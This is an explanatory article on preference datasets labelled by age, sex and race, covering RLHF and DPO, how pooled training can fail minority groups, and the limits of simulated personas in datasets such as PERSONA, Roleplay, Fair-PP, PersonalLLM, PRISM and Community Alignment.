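# Preference datasets labelled by age, sex and race as a test of whether AI alignment serves different groups of users

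## Why ask whether alignment serves different groups?

A demographically labelled preference dataset records people's choices between a language model's answers, along with each person's age, sex, race or other attributes. Researchers use these datasets to test whether alignment, the tuning of a model towards what people want from it, works as well for a 70-year-old as for a 25-year-old, or for Black users as for white users.

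The question arises because the raters, the people whose judgements tune a model, are often few and unlike its users. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, gathered what early tuning studies had recorded about their raters. In one widely known study, 28 people supplied more than 80% of the feedback. All of them lived in the United States, none was 55 or older, and one was Black. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, argue that raters' own standpoints pass into what a model learns to value. Outsiders can seldom check this, since public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographics, as *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) points out. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older tuning method explained below.)

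### From a choice to a tuned model

A preference dataset is made up of preference pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a rater chose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One answer offers the support of the user's faith, and the other offers secular comfort. The pair does not record how strongly the rater felt, or whether the rater would have preferred a third answer.

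To learn from such records, developers need an assumption about how choices come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward, and turns two rewards into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ to that prompt, $e$ is 2.718…, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. If the rewards are equal, the rater picks each answer half the time. If they differ by 1, the rater picks the answer with the higher reward 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, 88% of the time. The difference $r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$ equals the log-odds of choosing $y_1$, which is the natural logarithm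 of the ratio of the probability of choosing $y_1$ to the probability of choosing $y_2$.

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to produce these scores. Developers often build it from a language model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, and they adjust its weights, written $\phi$, to minimise this loss:

$$L_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

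The chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "lose"). The logistic function $\sigma$ converts a lead into a probability, as in the figures above, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset. The loss is small when chosen answers score well above rejected ones. In RLHF, the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the scores. A penalty, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the language model from drifting far from its starting point.

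Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution for any given reward. The ideal tuned model takes the probability that the untuned model gave to an answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by a factor that makes all the probabilities add up to one. That equation also works in reverse: the probabilities of a tuned model imply a reward. The awkward factor, which nobody can cheaply compute, depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

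$$L_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{ref}(y \mid x)$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the untuned model. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, relative to the frozen copy, and makes the largest corrections on pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that this comparison with the frozen copy keeps the penalty on drifting in the formula.

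Both losses contain a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Neither contains the rater.

### How an average fails a minority

Suppose 80% of raters belong to group X and choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time. The other 20% belong to group Y and choose A only 30% of the time. Pooled training fits one model to both groups' preferences, and A wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the combined comparisons. The best-fitting reward model therefore scores A above B by log(0.78/0.22), or about 1.27. If it were fitted to group Y alone, the difference would be log(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85, so B would score higher. The model trained on pooled data learns to prefer A, which group Y rejects 70% of the time.

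Tuning can favour A much more strongly than the 78% suggests. DPO shifts the model's log-odds of A against B by A's reward lead divided by $\beta$. If the untuned model is equally likely to give either answer and $\beta$ is 1, the ideal tuned model gives A 78% of the time and still sometimes gives the answer group Y wants. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, the odds for A rise to roughly 300,000 to one, so users almost never see B, even though it received 22% of the choices.

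Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *MaxMin-RLHF*. A single reward model fits the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The resulting shortfall for a group has a minimum size, which grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the data shrinks. Collecting more data in the same proportions does not remove this minimum.

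The proof makes simplifying assumptions, such as that the reward is linear in the features of an answer, but an experiment in the same paper shows the same pattern. GPT-4 simulated two groups of users with different written preferences, and one reward model learned from both. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one, it predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than chance.

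Overall accuracy in that experiment fell from 69% to 57% with the two groups weighted equally. Weighted ten to one, like the training data, it would have stayed at 69%. A test set with the same skew as the training set can therefore hide the problem, which is a practical reason to score groups separately. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used real people's ratings to simulate choosing a chatbot. When the ratings came from 100 white Americans instead of a representative 100, the population as a whole seemed to do slightly better, but non-white participants did worse.

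An obvious fix is to make the reward depend on the rater. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, write the reward as $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ is the user, so the same answer can score high for one person and low for another. But one person rarely supplies enough choices to learn from, so researchers can pool data from people who plausibly want similar things. Age, sex and race are convenient ways to group people, but they may not be the ones that track preferences best.

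### Where a group label comes from

Self-reported labels can be wrong or incomplete, but they are the safest kind because the same real person states their age, gender and ethnicity and then chooses between answers. Two datasets with such labels are PRISM, which has 1,500 participants, and Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built from 3,603 raters in five countries.

Opinion polls are a cheaper alternative. OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from US surveys, breaks down answers by demographic group, so a researcher can treat each group's most common answer as its choice. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) used these groups as stand-ins for users to test whether a market of AI providers could serve everyone, and found some groups harder to align than others. However, the people polled never compared two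 chatbot answers. Using only the most common answer also discards disagreement within a group. If four options draw 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of older women, the group is assigned an answer that 60% of its members did not pick.

An assigned label belongs to an invented persona, not a real person. The researcher writes a profile with an age, a sex and often other attributes, and a language model makes the choice on the persona's behalf. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün created 5,000 of these personas, called "villagers", with attributes drawn largely from US census distributions, and obtained 50,000 preference pairs from them. This method avoids privacy problems and lets the researcher set the population's make-up exactly. However, a difference between two groups of villagers is first of all a difference in how a language model simulates them.

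A label such as "Female, 65+" looks the same in a data file whether a woman typed it herself or it came from a column in a poll or a line in a prompt.

### What "age", "sex" and "race" stand for

Preference datasets nearly always record age in brackets. PRISM has six, from 18–24 to 65+, and its oldest bracket puts a 65-year-old together with a 90-year-old. Only 106 of the 1,500 participants are 65 or older, and none are under 18.

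Preference datasets usually record gender rather than sex. PRISM let participants choose female, male, or non-binary or third gender, describe themselves in their own words, or decline to say. It recorded 757 participants as male, 718 as female and 21 as non-binary. The last group is too small for most statistical comparisons, so analyses of PRISM by gender tend to compare men with women. Berber and Oğuztüzün allowed only two values, in the proportions of the 2020 US census (50.9% female, 49.1% male). They say they did this to match the census data, which records sex.

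Race labels are harder to apply across different settings than age or sex labels. Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their ethnicity in their own words and received 264 different descriptions. GPT-4 Turbo sorted them first and made mistakes, such as classifying "american" as white. Two of the researchers then reviewed the cases by hand and agreed on 94% before discussing them. The final counts were 969 white participants, 122 Black or African, 122 Hispanic or Latino, 95 Asian, 68 mixed, 14 Middle Eastern or Arab and 8 Indigenous. Some of their analyses combine the smallest groups into "Other", a category they acknowledge has limited real-world meaning.

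Even the larger racial and ethnic categories differ between countries. The UK census lists Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese people under "Asian", a label that would cover nearly everyone in India. Zhang and colleagues ran a survey in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and matched their sample to the national population by race only in the United States. They balanced the raters of Community Alignment by ethnicity within each of the five countries, but ethnic groups in different countries are still not necessarily equivalent, and a gap between Black and white raters in Chicago may not exist in São Paulo.

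Each person also has all these labels at once. If age, gender and ethnicity were independent in PRISM, it would contain about four Black women aged 65 or over. Kirk and colleagues say they have too few participants to test such combinations.

### Different preferences and unequal benefit

Whether groups prefer different things is a separate question from whether a tuning method benefits them unequally, but it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to both.

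In the 80/20 example, an untuned model that gives A and B equally often matches half of each group's choices. If pooled training makes it always give A, it matches 90% of group X's choices and 30% of group Y's. The alignment gain, meaning how much better the tuned model matches a group than the untuned one did, is 40 percentage points for group X and minus 20 for group Y. Here the difference in preferences causes the difference in benefit. But a model given each user's group could give A to group X and B to group Y, and both would gain even though they still disagree. Two groups with identical preferences can also benefit unequally if one mostly asks about subjects that the training pairs hardly cover.

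Berber and Oğuztüzün argue that preferences may legitimately vary between groups, but that the benefits of alignment should be equitable. Their test therefore counts a method as fair when the average gain is about the same in every group. That standard is open to dispute, because equal gains don't reduce the gap for a group that started behind.

Preference data can hide differences between groups, because raters can only express a difference that the available answers allow. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four answers from 21 language models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained at least one answer that leaned towards traditional values. Religious and secular raters who see four secular answers may well choose alike.

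A model's match with a group's opinions also doesn't show whether alignment benefited that group, because there is no earlier measurement to compare it with. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compared reward models with the opinions of demographic groups in OpinionQA and PRISM. How closely they matched depended mainly on the reward model and much less on the group, although some groups consistently ranked above others. These results show which groups' opinions the reward models match best, but not whether tuning with those models would help or hurt anyone.

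Telling whether a group benefits from alignment requires comparing the tuned model with the untuned one. *Beyond a Global Norm* (2026) made this comparison for several ways of adapting a model to each PRISM participant's tolerance for toxic language. Most methods improved the match for most racial groups, but the best method for white participants was not the best for Asian participants, and one method worsened the match for mixed-race participants. The paper urges caution because group sizes differ and the tolerance scores come from an automatic toxicity rater. PRISM has only 68 mixed-race participants in total, so a few unusual people could account for the worse match in that group.

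## How are preferences assigned to invented personas?

Splitting a dataset by age, sex and race soon leaves few real raters in each group. Researchers also cannot easily call the same people back to rate a model tuned a year later. Invented personas avoid both problems, since researchers can generate thousands of them and use them to rate new answers at any time. But a language model has to supply each persona's preferences.

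*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset that several later projects either copy or argue against. The paper appeared at COLING, a computational linguistics conference, in January 2025. The dataset contains 1,586 personas and 317,200 preference pairs, and no real person made any of the recorded choices.

### From census records to profiles

Published census tables mostly give totals for one attribute at a time, with few combinations. Castricato and colleagues therefore started from the microdata of the American Community Survey, a large survey by the US Census Bureau. Each row holds one respondent's answers, so a person's age stays linked to that person's income, ancestry and marital status.

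They sampled some of these attributes, assembled a profile and asked GPT-4 whether it was consistent. For example, a profile of a child earning hundreds of thousands of dollars a year would fail. The filter removed about 8.5% of the profiles. Because it relied on GPT-4, it may also have removed some unusual but real combinations.

The survey doesn't cover religion, politics or personality, so Castricato and colleagues added them in later steps. They generated scores for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) from published probabilities. They took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a hand-made list, and GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle. There are 33 attributes in all.

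One finished profile describes a 73-year-old woman born in the Philippines, a retired manager with an income of $178,900. She is a married liberal Democrat who is extremely extraverted, not very agreeable, and keen on gardening. Another describes a ten-year-old girl in third grade who likes drawing and is "too young to have political views".

Castricato and colleagues took 8,011 prompts from PRISM, whose participants were all adults, and dropped any that lacked a question mark or had fewer than five words. They then removed those that GPT-4 classified as uncontroversial, which left 3,868. Each of the 1,586 personas received 200 prompts, giving the 317,200 pairs. Because the prompts were chosen to provoke disagreement, they may show a larger gap between groups than everyday use would, since people also ask for things like recipes and spreadsheet help.

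Castricato and colleagues matched prompts to personas at random. In PRISM, people started their own conversations, so a model could learn which group asks about a topic most and adopt that group's opinions on it. Random matching prevents that shortcut. It also removes one way real groups can benefit unequally, which is by asking about different things.

### One record, step by step

Suppose the 73-year-old's prompt is about whether the retirement age should rise. GPT-4 first answers without seeing her profile, and Castricato and colleagues treat this answer as what a "representative" user would get. GPT-4 then receives her profile and an instruction to imagine being her and explain what in the answer would and wouldn't appeal to her. It then rewrites the answer to fit that critique, without openly mentioning her attributes. The dataset records the rewrite as chosen and the first answer as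 rejected.

At this point, neither a person nor a simulated persona has compared the two answers. Castricato and colleagues assume that the persona would prefer the one rewritten for her. To check this, they had GPT-4 play the persona and choose, and it picked the rewrite 96% of the time. The dataset still includes all 200 pairs for every persona, so if that rate holds throughout, about 12,700 recorded choices are the opposite of what GPT-4 would choose.

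This method limits what the pairs can show about groups. The default answer is the rejected answer in every pair, so the recorded choices can't show whether GPT-4's default answers already suit some groups better than others. The personas also don't judge the same pairs, so the data can't show whether they would disagree about one. Even if a young man and an old woman receive the same question, each has a different rewrite as the chosen answer.

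The instructions to GPT-4 also give every persona a preference for short answers, whatever its profile contains. The critique instructions say that the persona "prefers short answers" and will hate a long suggestion, and the rewrite instructions require fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than the original. If GPT-4 always complied, a model that had learned only to pick the shorter answer, and nothing about any group, would match every recorded choice. It would then show a large alignment gain and no gap between groups.

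### When one model writes, chooses and judges

GPT-4 checked the profiles, filled in parts of them, selected the prompts, wrote both answers and then judged which one the persona would prefer. Castricato and colleagues used a single model to write and judge the answers for two reasons. If answers come from models of different ability, as in PRISM, a rater may prefer one because it is better written or more accurate, which has little to do with the rater's values. And a judge that shares the preferences behind the data lets other researchers repeat a test under the same conditions.

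GPT-4's mistakes about a group can go unnoticed because GPT-4 also does the checking. Suppose it expects women over 65 to want reassurance, while 70% of real women over 65 prefer the plainer original. GPT-4 writes reassuring rewrites, then plays an older woman and approves of 96% of them. A model tuned on these pairs learns to reassure, and GPT-4 as LLM judge gives it a high score, although only 30% of real women over 65 prefer the reassuring version. If GPT-4 understood men of the same age correctly, the two groups would get similar scores, which would hide the real gap in how well the model serves them.

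So the 96% measures how consistently GPT-4 applies its own idea of a persona. Consistency matters because a judge that contradicted itself would be useless. Testing whether that idea fits the people the label describes requires comparing GPT-4's choices with theirs.

### Which attributes move a choice?

Castricato and colleagues also tested how much each attribute affects the personas' choices. For each attribute, they made 40 personas with three other attributes each, then copied each persona and added the tested attribute. Both versions chose between answers to the same 20 questions. If adding "race: Asian" changes many of the choices, race strongly influences the simulation.

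They measured agreement between the two versions with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of questions on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each chose independently at their usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters agree on 80% of questions. If each picks the first answer half the time, chance gives 50% agreement, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each picks the first answer 90% of the time, chance gives 82% agreement, and the same 80% gives a kappa of about −0.1.

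No single attribute dominated the choices. We can't infer from this how large the gap between two groups would be, because an attribute can change many individual choices in opposite directions and leave the group average unchanged. The test personas also had at most four attributes, whereas a full profile lists "Female" with about thirty other entries. Several of those, such as political views, are more directly relevant to a controversial question.

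Age may have especially little effect on the models' answers. In a separate experiment, Castricato and colleagues had several models summarise the parts of a profile relevant to a question before answering it. This produced the best personalised answers of the methods they tried, and the summaries left out age and lifestyle more often than other details. A small age gap in simulated data could therefore arise because age has little effect on a model's answers, even if older and younger people want different answers.

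### What the human check tested

Castricato and colleagues tested whether people would make the same choices as the models. They recruited 80 participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies, and assigned four to each of 20 personas. Each participant read one persona's profile and, for each of ten questions, picked the candidate answer they thought that persona would prefer. The researchers then compared the majority answer from three of the four participants with the choices of GPT-4 and three other models.

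GPT-4's kappa with the participants was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, which is usually called substantial agreement. Castricato and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can express a persona's preferences much as a human would. They also report that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more than GPT-4 did, which makes the comparison between models harder to interpret. The kappa for any single persona is rough, because each persona had ten questions and one changed answer moves kappa by about 0.2 when chance agreement is 50%.

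Like GPT-4, the human participants were imitating the persona. Castricato and colleagues did not recruit them to match the profiles, and told them to answer as the persona rather than from their own preferences. A 25-year-old man could have been answering as a 73-year-old woman. The study therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that people and GPT-4 draw similar conclusions from the same description. Their agreement goes up if both rely on the same stereotype.

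The profiles also made the task easier by including core values and entertainment preferences. Someone can agree that a keen gardener would like an answer about gardening without knowing anything about older women. Testing the demographic labels would require real people from those groups to choose for themselves. It would also require far more than 20 profiles, so that the results could be split by age, sex and race.

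### Choosing between ready-made answers

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) avoided one weakness of this method by writing the answers first and choosing between them afterwards. They wanted to train a model to adapt to a new user after seeing a few of that user's choices. For Roleplay, one part of their data, they generated 1,500 personas, 30 for each combination of age, gender and geographic location.

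GPT-4o wrote the questions, some for everyone and some tied to a trait, such as retirement for an older person. A language model then listed several viewpoints on each question, and several models wrote answers from those viewpoints. For a question about learning to cook, Singh and colleagues suggest that a YouTube video may suit a younger, tech-savvy person, while a recipe book or a class may suit an older person. GPT-4o received a persona's description with two answers and picked one. Either answer could win, unlike in *PERSONA*. GPT-4o judged each pair twice, with the order of the answers reversed, and the researchers discarded pairs where the order changed the result.

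The profiles often gave GPT-4o too little information to choose consistently. If a profile didn't mention diet, GPT-4o might choose vegan cakes for a persona in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. Singh and colleagues solved this by having a model pick a preference at random whenever the profile didn't say enough, then add a line to the profile so that later choices would agree with that preference. After several rounds, GPT-4o labelled the pairs again using the longer profile.

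The effect was measured by asking GPT-4o to make the same choice ten times and calculating the entropy of its answers, a measure of unpredictability that is 0 when the answer never changes and 0.69 when the answers split evenly. Average entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.13, equivalent, for a single pair, to going from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. The original profiles, built from age, gender and location, therefore did little to determine GPT-4o's choices. Most of the consistency came from details added later for that purpose.

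If those details really are random, they increase the variation within each group and reduce the average differences between groups. But a language model prompted to choose at random may still tend to pick details that fit a stereotype of the persona, and the profile would then present the stereotype as a personal quirk.

A demographic label may have little to do with a persona's choice, as one published record shows. The persona is a 46-year-old Asian woman who works as a journalist, likes new skills and sustainable practices, and is interested in Feng Shui. She asks for a family film. The chosen answer recommends *Hunt for the Wilderpeople*, an independent comedy from New Zealand, and the rejected one recommends an educational documentary about trees. Her interest in sustainability would have justified the documentary just as well. Neither her age nor her sex explains the choice, and race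 was not one of the three traits that Singh and colleagues started from.

The researchers also regenerated data when personas disagreed with each other too much, because their training method needed some overlap between users. This is sensible for teaching a model to adapt, but using the data to measure gaps between groups calls for caution, because the researchers partly chose how much the personas disagree.

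Singh and colleagues had 50 participants make some choices and then compare new answers. Participants preferred answers from the model trained on Roleplay to those from the untuned model 68% of the time. This is good evidence that practice on invented users can teach a model to learn from a real user's choices. The study didn't test whether a persona labelled "female, 65" chooses as such women do, because the model adapted to each participant's own choices and didn't need a demographic label.

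### How simulated choices become "ground truth"

Later researchers can easily treat a dataset's labels as more than they are. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied how to spend a limited budget for human feedback when a cheap model labels everything else. They tested their method on six Roleplay collections, five for continents and one mixed. The African collection, for instance, records a choice by each of 77 personas on 612 prompts.

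Their experiment used the synthetic choices stored in Roleplay as both the "human" and the "ground-truth" labels. The AI labels came from Qwen3-4B, a small model. Using "human" labels for 20% of the comparisons recovered 75–86% of the average difference between training only on AI labels and training only on "ground-truth" labels. This result therefore shows how well the method allocates a labelling budget when one model's choices stand in for people's and another model predicts them.

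Ding and colleagues state in an appendix that language models labelled the Roleplay preferences. They also asked 13 people to rank generated answers by how well the answers suited a persona, but acknowledge that this doesn't measure the satisfaction of the people being modelled. These experiments don't test whether the method works equally well with real feedback.

### Starting from survey findings instead of demographics

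*Fair-PP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took its personas from a survey of values. In 2020, More in Common and the pollster YouGov divided the British public into seven segments, such as Progressive Activists, Disengaged Battlers and Backbone Conservatives. Zhou and colleagues wrote a paragraph about each segment and had GPT-4o-mini answer 34,089 questions about social equity once for each segment, which produced 238,623 records.

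The survey shows that such segments exist and what their members broadly think, but it doesn't contain their answers to these 34,089 questions. GPT-4o-mini generated those answers, and Zhou and colleagues note that human responses or validation could improve the data. Some of the profiles also nearly state the answers. The paragraph for Backbone Conservatives describes them as negative about immigration, less concerned about racism and in favour of spending cuts, and the questions cover fairness towards war refugees and racial minorities.

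The questions in Fair-PP are about women, Black Americans, Muslims, elderly people and two dozen other social groups, which makes it easy to mistake for a demographic preference dataset. One question might be whether elderly people should receive a benefit on merit or equally, but no elderly persona answers it. The data can therefore show how a simulated conservative and a simulated progressive differ over the treatment of older people, but not what older people prefer.

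Each segment also has only one profile. Every simulated Progressive Activist, for example, is built from the same one, so nobody can measure how much members of a segment disagree with each other.

### Simulated users with no demographics

Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) rejected demographic personas in *PersonalLLM*. They consider it reductive to judge people's tastes by race or gender, and they argue that doing so also works poorly because the simulated users end up too alike.

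To test this, researchers collected eight answers from strong language models to each of 10,402 prompts. On the 1,000 prompts held out for testing, a reward model scored the eight answers for each of 500 short persona descriptions. For about 90% of these prompts, the same answer scored highest for more than half the personas.

Their alternative builds a user out of ten existing reward models, each of which scores answers somewhat differently. User $i$ scores an answer with a weighted sum:

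$$R^i(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w^i_b \, RM_b(x,y)$$

The weights $w^i_b$ add up to one and determine how much each reward model $RM_b$ counts in user $i$'s score for a response. Suppose there are only two reward models. The first gives a story 2 points and a bulleted list 1, and the second gives the story 0 and the list 3. A user who puts 90% of the weight on the first model scores the story 1.8 and the list 1.2, and so prefers the story. A user who weights the models equally scores the story 1 and the list 2, and so prefers the list.

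Zollo and colleagues drew the reward-model weights at random for 1,000 users. One parameter controls how much the users differ. Low values make most users each closely match one reward model, while high values make all users similar to one another. With the settings they tested, a majority of users preferred the same answer on only about half the prompts.

This is a fair warning about persona prompting, but the comparison has limits. A single reward model was used for all 500 personas, and the descriptions may have had little effect on its scores. We also don't know how much real people would disagree about the same eight answers. If most of them would also prefer the same answer, the more varied population would be less realistic.

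Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their simulated users closely resemble real people, but they compared them with real survey responses from OpinionQA. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the simulated population scored 0.839 against the US public as a whole, 0.833 against Black respondents and 0.832 against white respondents. It scored 0.840 against people aged 18–29 and 0.818 against those over 65. It scored higher than the language models in an earlier study for 59 of 60 demographic groups. However, each comparison used the same simulated population, and none of its users has an age, sex or race. PersonalLLM can therefore test whether a method adapts to varied tastes, but not whether it serves older women and younger men equally well.

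### Decisions that limit what the data can show

Researchers first decide which attributes to include in each persona's profile. Listing only age, sex and race pushes the model to base its choice on those labels, because it knows nothing else about the persona. If the profile has thirty attributes, the model has other reasons to choose, and the gap in preferences between groups may shrink. Neither gap is the true one, and a result from one kind of profile may not hold for the other.

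The way a researcher combines attributes also affects the mix of personas. Suppose 18% of a population is over 65, and 6% of the whole population is widowed, compared with 25% of the over-65s. Among 1,000 personas, 180 will be over 65. If the researcher draws age and marital status independently, about 11 of those 180 will be widowed. If the researcher draws both from the same census row, about 45 will be.

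Joint sampling is better for studying how a method serves older people as they live, but an age gap in such data may partly reflect widowhood, income or race. Independent sampling breaks those links, so it is better for isolating how the age label alone affects the model's choices, though it produces some implausible people. Roleplay has equal numbers of personas for each combination of age, gender and location, which gives it the same advantage for those three traits. Researchers who want a realistic population can use NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, a collection of invented profiles matched to US census distributions. It contains no choices, however, and a realistic mix of profiles does not make the choices generated for them realistic.

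When a model writes a separate answer for each persona, the model's learned associations with the group shape the options before any choice is made. Giving every persona the same pairs of answers makes disagreements directly comparable, but the pairs must contain answers that the groups would actually disagree about.

The model that makes the choices can matter as much as the profile. Zhou and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, the same description of a Disengaged Traditionalist that GPT-4o-mini had used, then compared the two models' answer patterns on a scale where 1 means identical. Llama's Traditionalist scored 0.72 against GPT-4o-mini's Traditionalist and 0.94 against GPT-4o-mini's Disengaged Battler, a different segment. Anyone who finds a group gap in simulated data can repeat the choices with a second model. If the gap disappears, it came from the first model, but a gap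 that remains may still come from a mistake both models make.

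## What do real people's choices show about group differences?

Several datasets record judgements from real people who reported their own age, gender and ethnicity. Groups usually differ modestly on average and sometimes sharply on a particular question, but these traits help little in predicting an individual's choices. The size of the group differences also depends on what people were asked to judge and who selected that material.

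### When people bring their own questions

PRISM has the widest reach, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues asked each participant to have six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. The participant wrote an opening message, up to four of 21 models replied, and the participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". This produced 8,011 conversations.

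The slider recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100, so unlike a preference pair, it captures how strongly someone preferred an answer. But people use sliders differently. If older people give an average score of 70 and younger people 60, the older people may like the answers more, or they may just give higher scores in general. Comparing how each person ranked the answers avoids this problem, but loses the information about how strong their preferences were.

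In the UK and the US, Kirk and colleagues recruited samples matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, with at least 300 people in each country. They later found that the samples differed somewhat from recent census figures, and partly corrected for this. Elsewhere they ran 33 national studies, with quotas to stop Europe and North America from dominating. All participants spoke English and did paid studies online, so those from countries where few people speak English may differ from most of their compatriots.

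Because people chose their own topics, the conversations are realistic, but differences between groups are hard to interpret. Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics, excluding the 30% that fitted none of them. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people, and Black participants asked less about climate change than white participants. The researchers found that 11% of the links they tested between a characteristic and a topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

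Groups with the same tastes can appear to have different ones if they ask about different topics. Suppose older and younger people both prefer chatbot M's answer 70% of the time on travel and 40% of the time on cooking. If 70% of older people's questions are about travel and the rest are about cooking, they prefer M in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 61% of their comparisons. If younger people ask in the opposite proportions, they prefer M in 49% of theirs, which leaves a 12-point gap between the age groups.

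Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing models only on opening messages from people who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. They still found that rankings differed by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the US than it did overall, Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. These were the largest moves in each region among the 21 models, so a typical move was smaller. Some of the movement must also be due to chance, because rankings based on random samples of 100 participants varied a lot between samples.

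People also preferred different answers when they sent near-identical messages. One cluster of such messages, "Does God exist?", came from seven religious and seven non-religious participants. In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite among four models, compared with 25% by chance. More than half the time, then, a US participant preferred another model, and this disagreement shows up without dividing people by demographic group.

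### Answers too alike to disagree about

Before collecting Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues compared the answers people want with the answers models give. They showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday prompts, each with four answers. The researchers had prepared three by hand, two from opposite ends of a scale of values and one in between. The fourth was the default answer of Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B.

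Most of the prompts used two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put individual autonomy first. People in every country were spread widely across both scales. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were secular and self-expressive, a combination that matched only 41% of people's preferences.

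Preference datasets usually draw their candidate answers from models like these, which can greatly reduce the measured gap between groups. Suppose religious raters pick a traditional answer 90% of the time when there is one, and secular raters pick it 30% of the time. If every set of answers included a traditional one, the gap would be 60 percentage points. But only 15% of the sets from the 21 models did. If the two groups choose alike in all the other sets, the gap across the whole dataset is 0.15 × 60 = 9 percentage points.

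Developers usually get several candidate answers by asking a model the same question several times with some randomness. More randomness changes the wording but doesn't reliably change the values behind it. Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The model can then take its earlier answers into account, so one secular answer makes another less likely. This method, which they call negatively correlated sampling, raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer from 30% to 53%. In the example above, the 9-point gap would become 36 points with the same raters.

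Next, the researchers tested whether a model could learn from such sets. They took the opening prompts from PRISM and paired them with three kinds of candidate answers: independent answers from Llama, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and deliberately different answers from Llama. GPT-4o then simulated a rater who judged answers by a single value, for example by always choosing the more traditional one. The researchers tuned Llama models on these choices and had GPT-4o compare the tuned models' answers with those of the untuned models.

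The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons that the tuned model wins, so 50% means tuning made no difference. Win rates stayed close to 50% after tuning on either kind of independently written answers, but rose to about 70–90% after tuning on deliberately different ones. The tuned model learned the value better from four contrasting answers by one model than from independent answers by 21 models.

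GPT-4o was an unusually easy rater to learn from, because it applied one value to every choice. If even its preferences were hard to detect in PRISM's answers, the mixed motives of real people would be harder. A small gap between groups in a model trained on PRISM is therefore weak evidence that the groups want the same things. But no person made these choices, so the win rates don't measure how well a tuned model would serve religious people or any other group. The judge also made mistakes, agreeing with hand-made labels 86% of the time on traditional versus secular values and 78% on the other scale.

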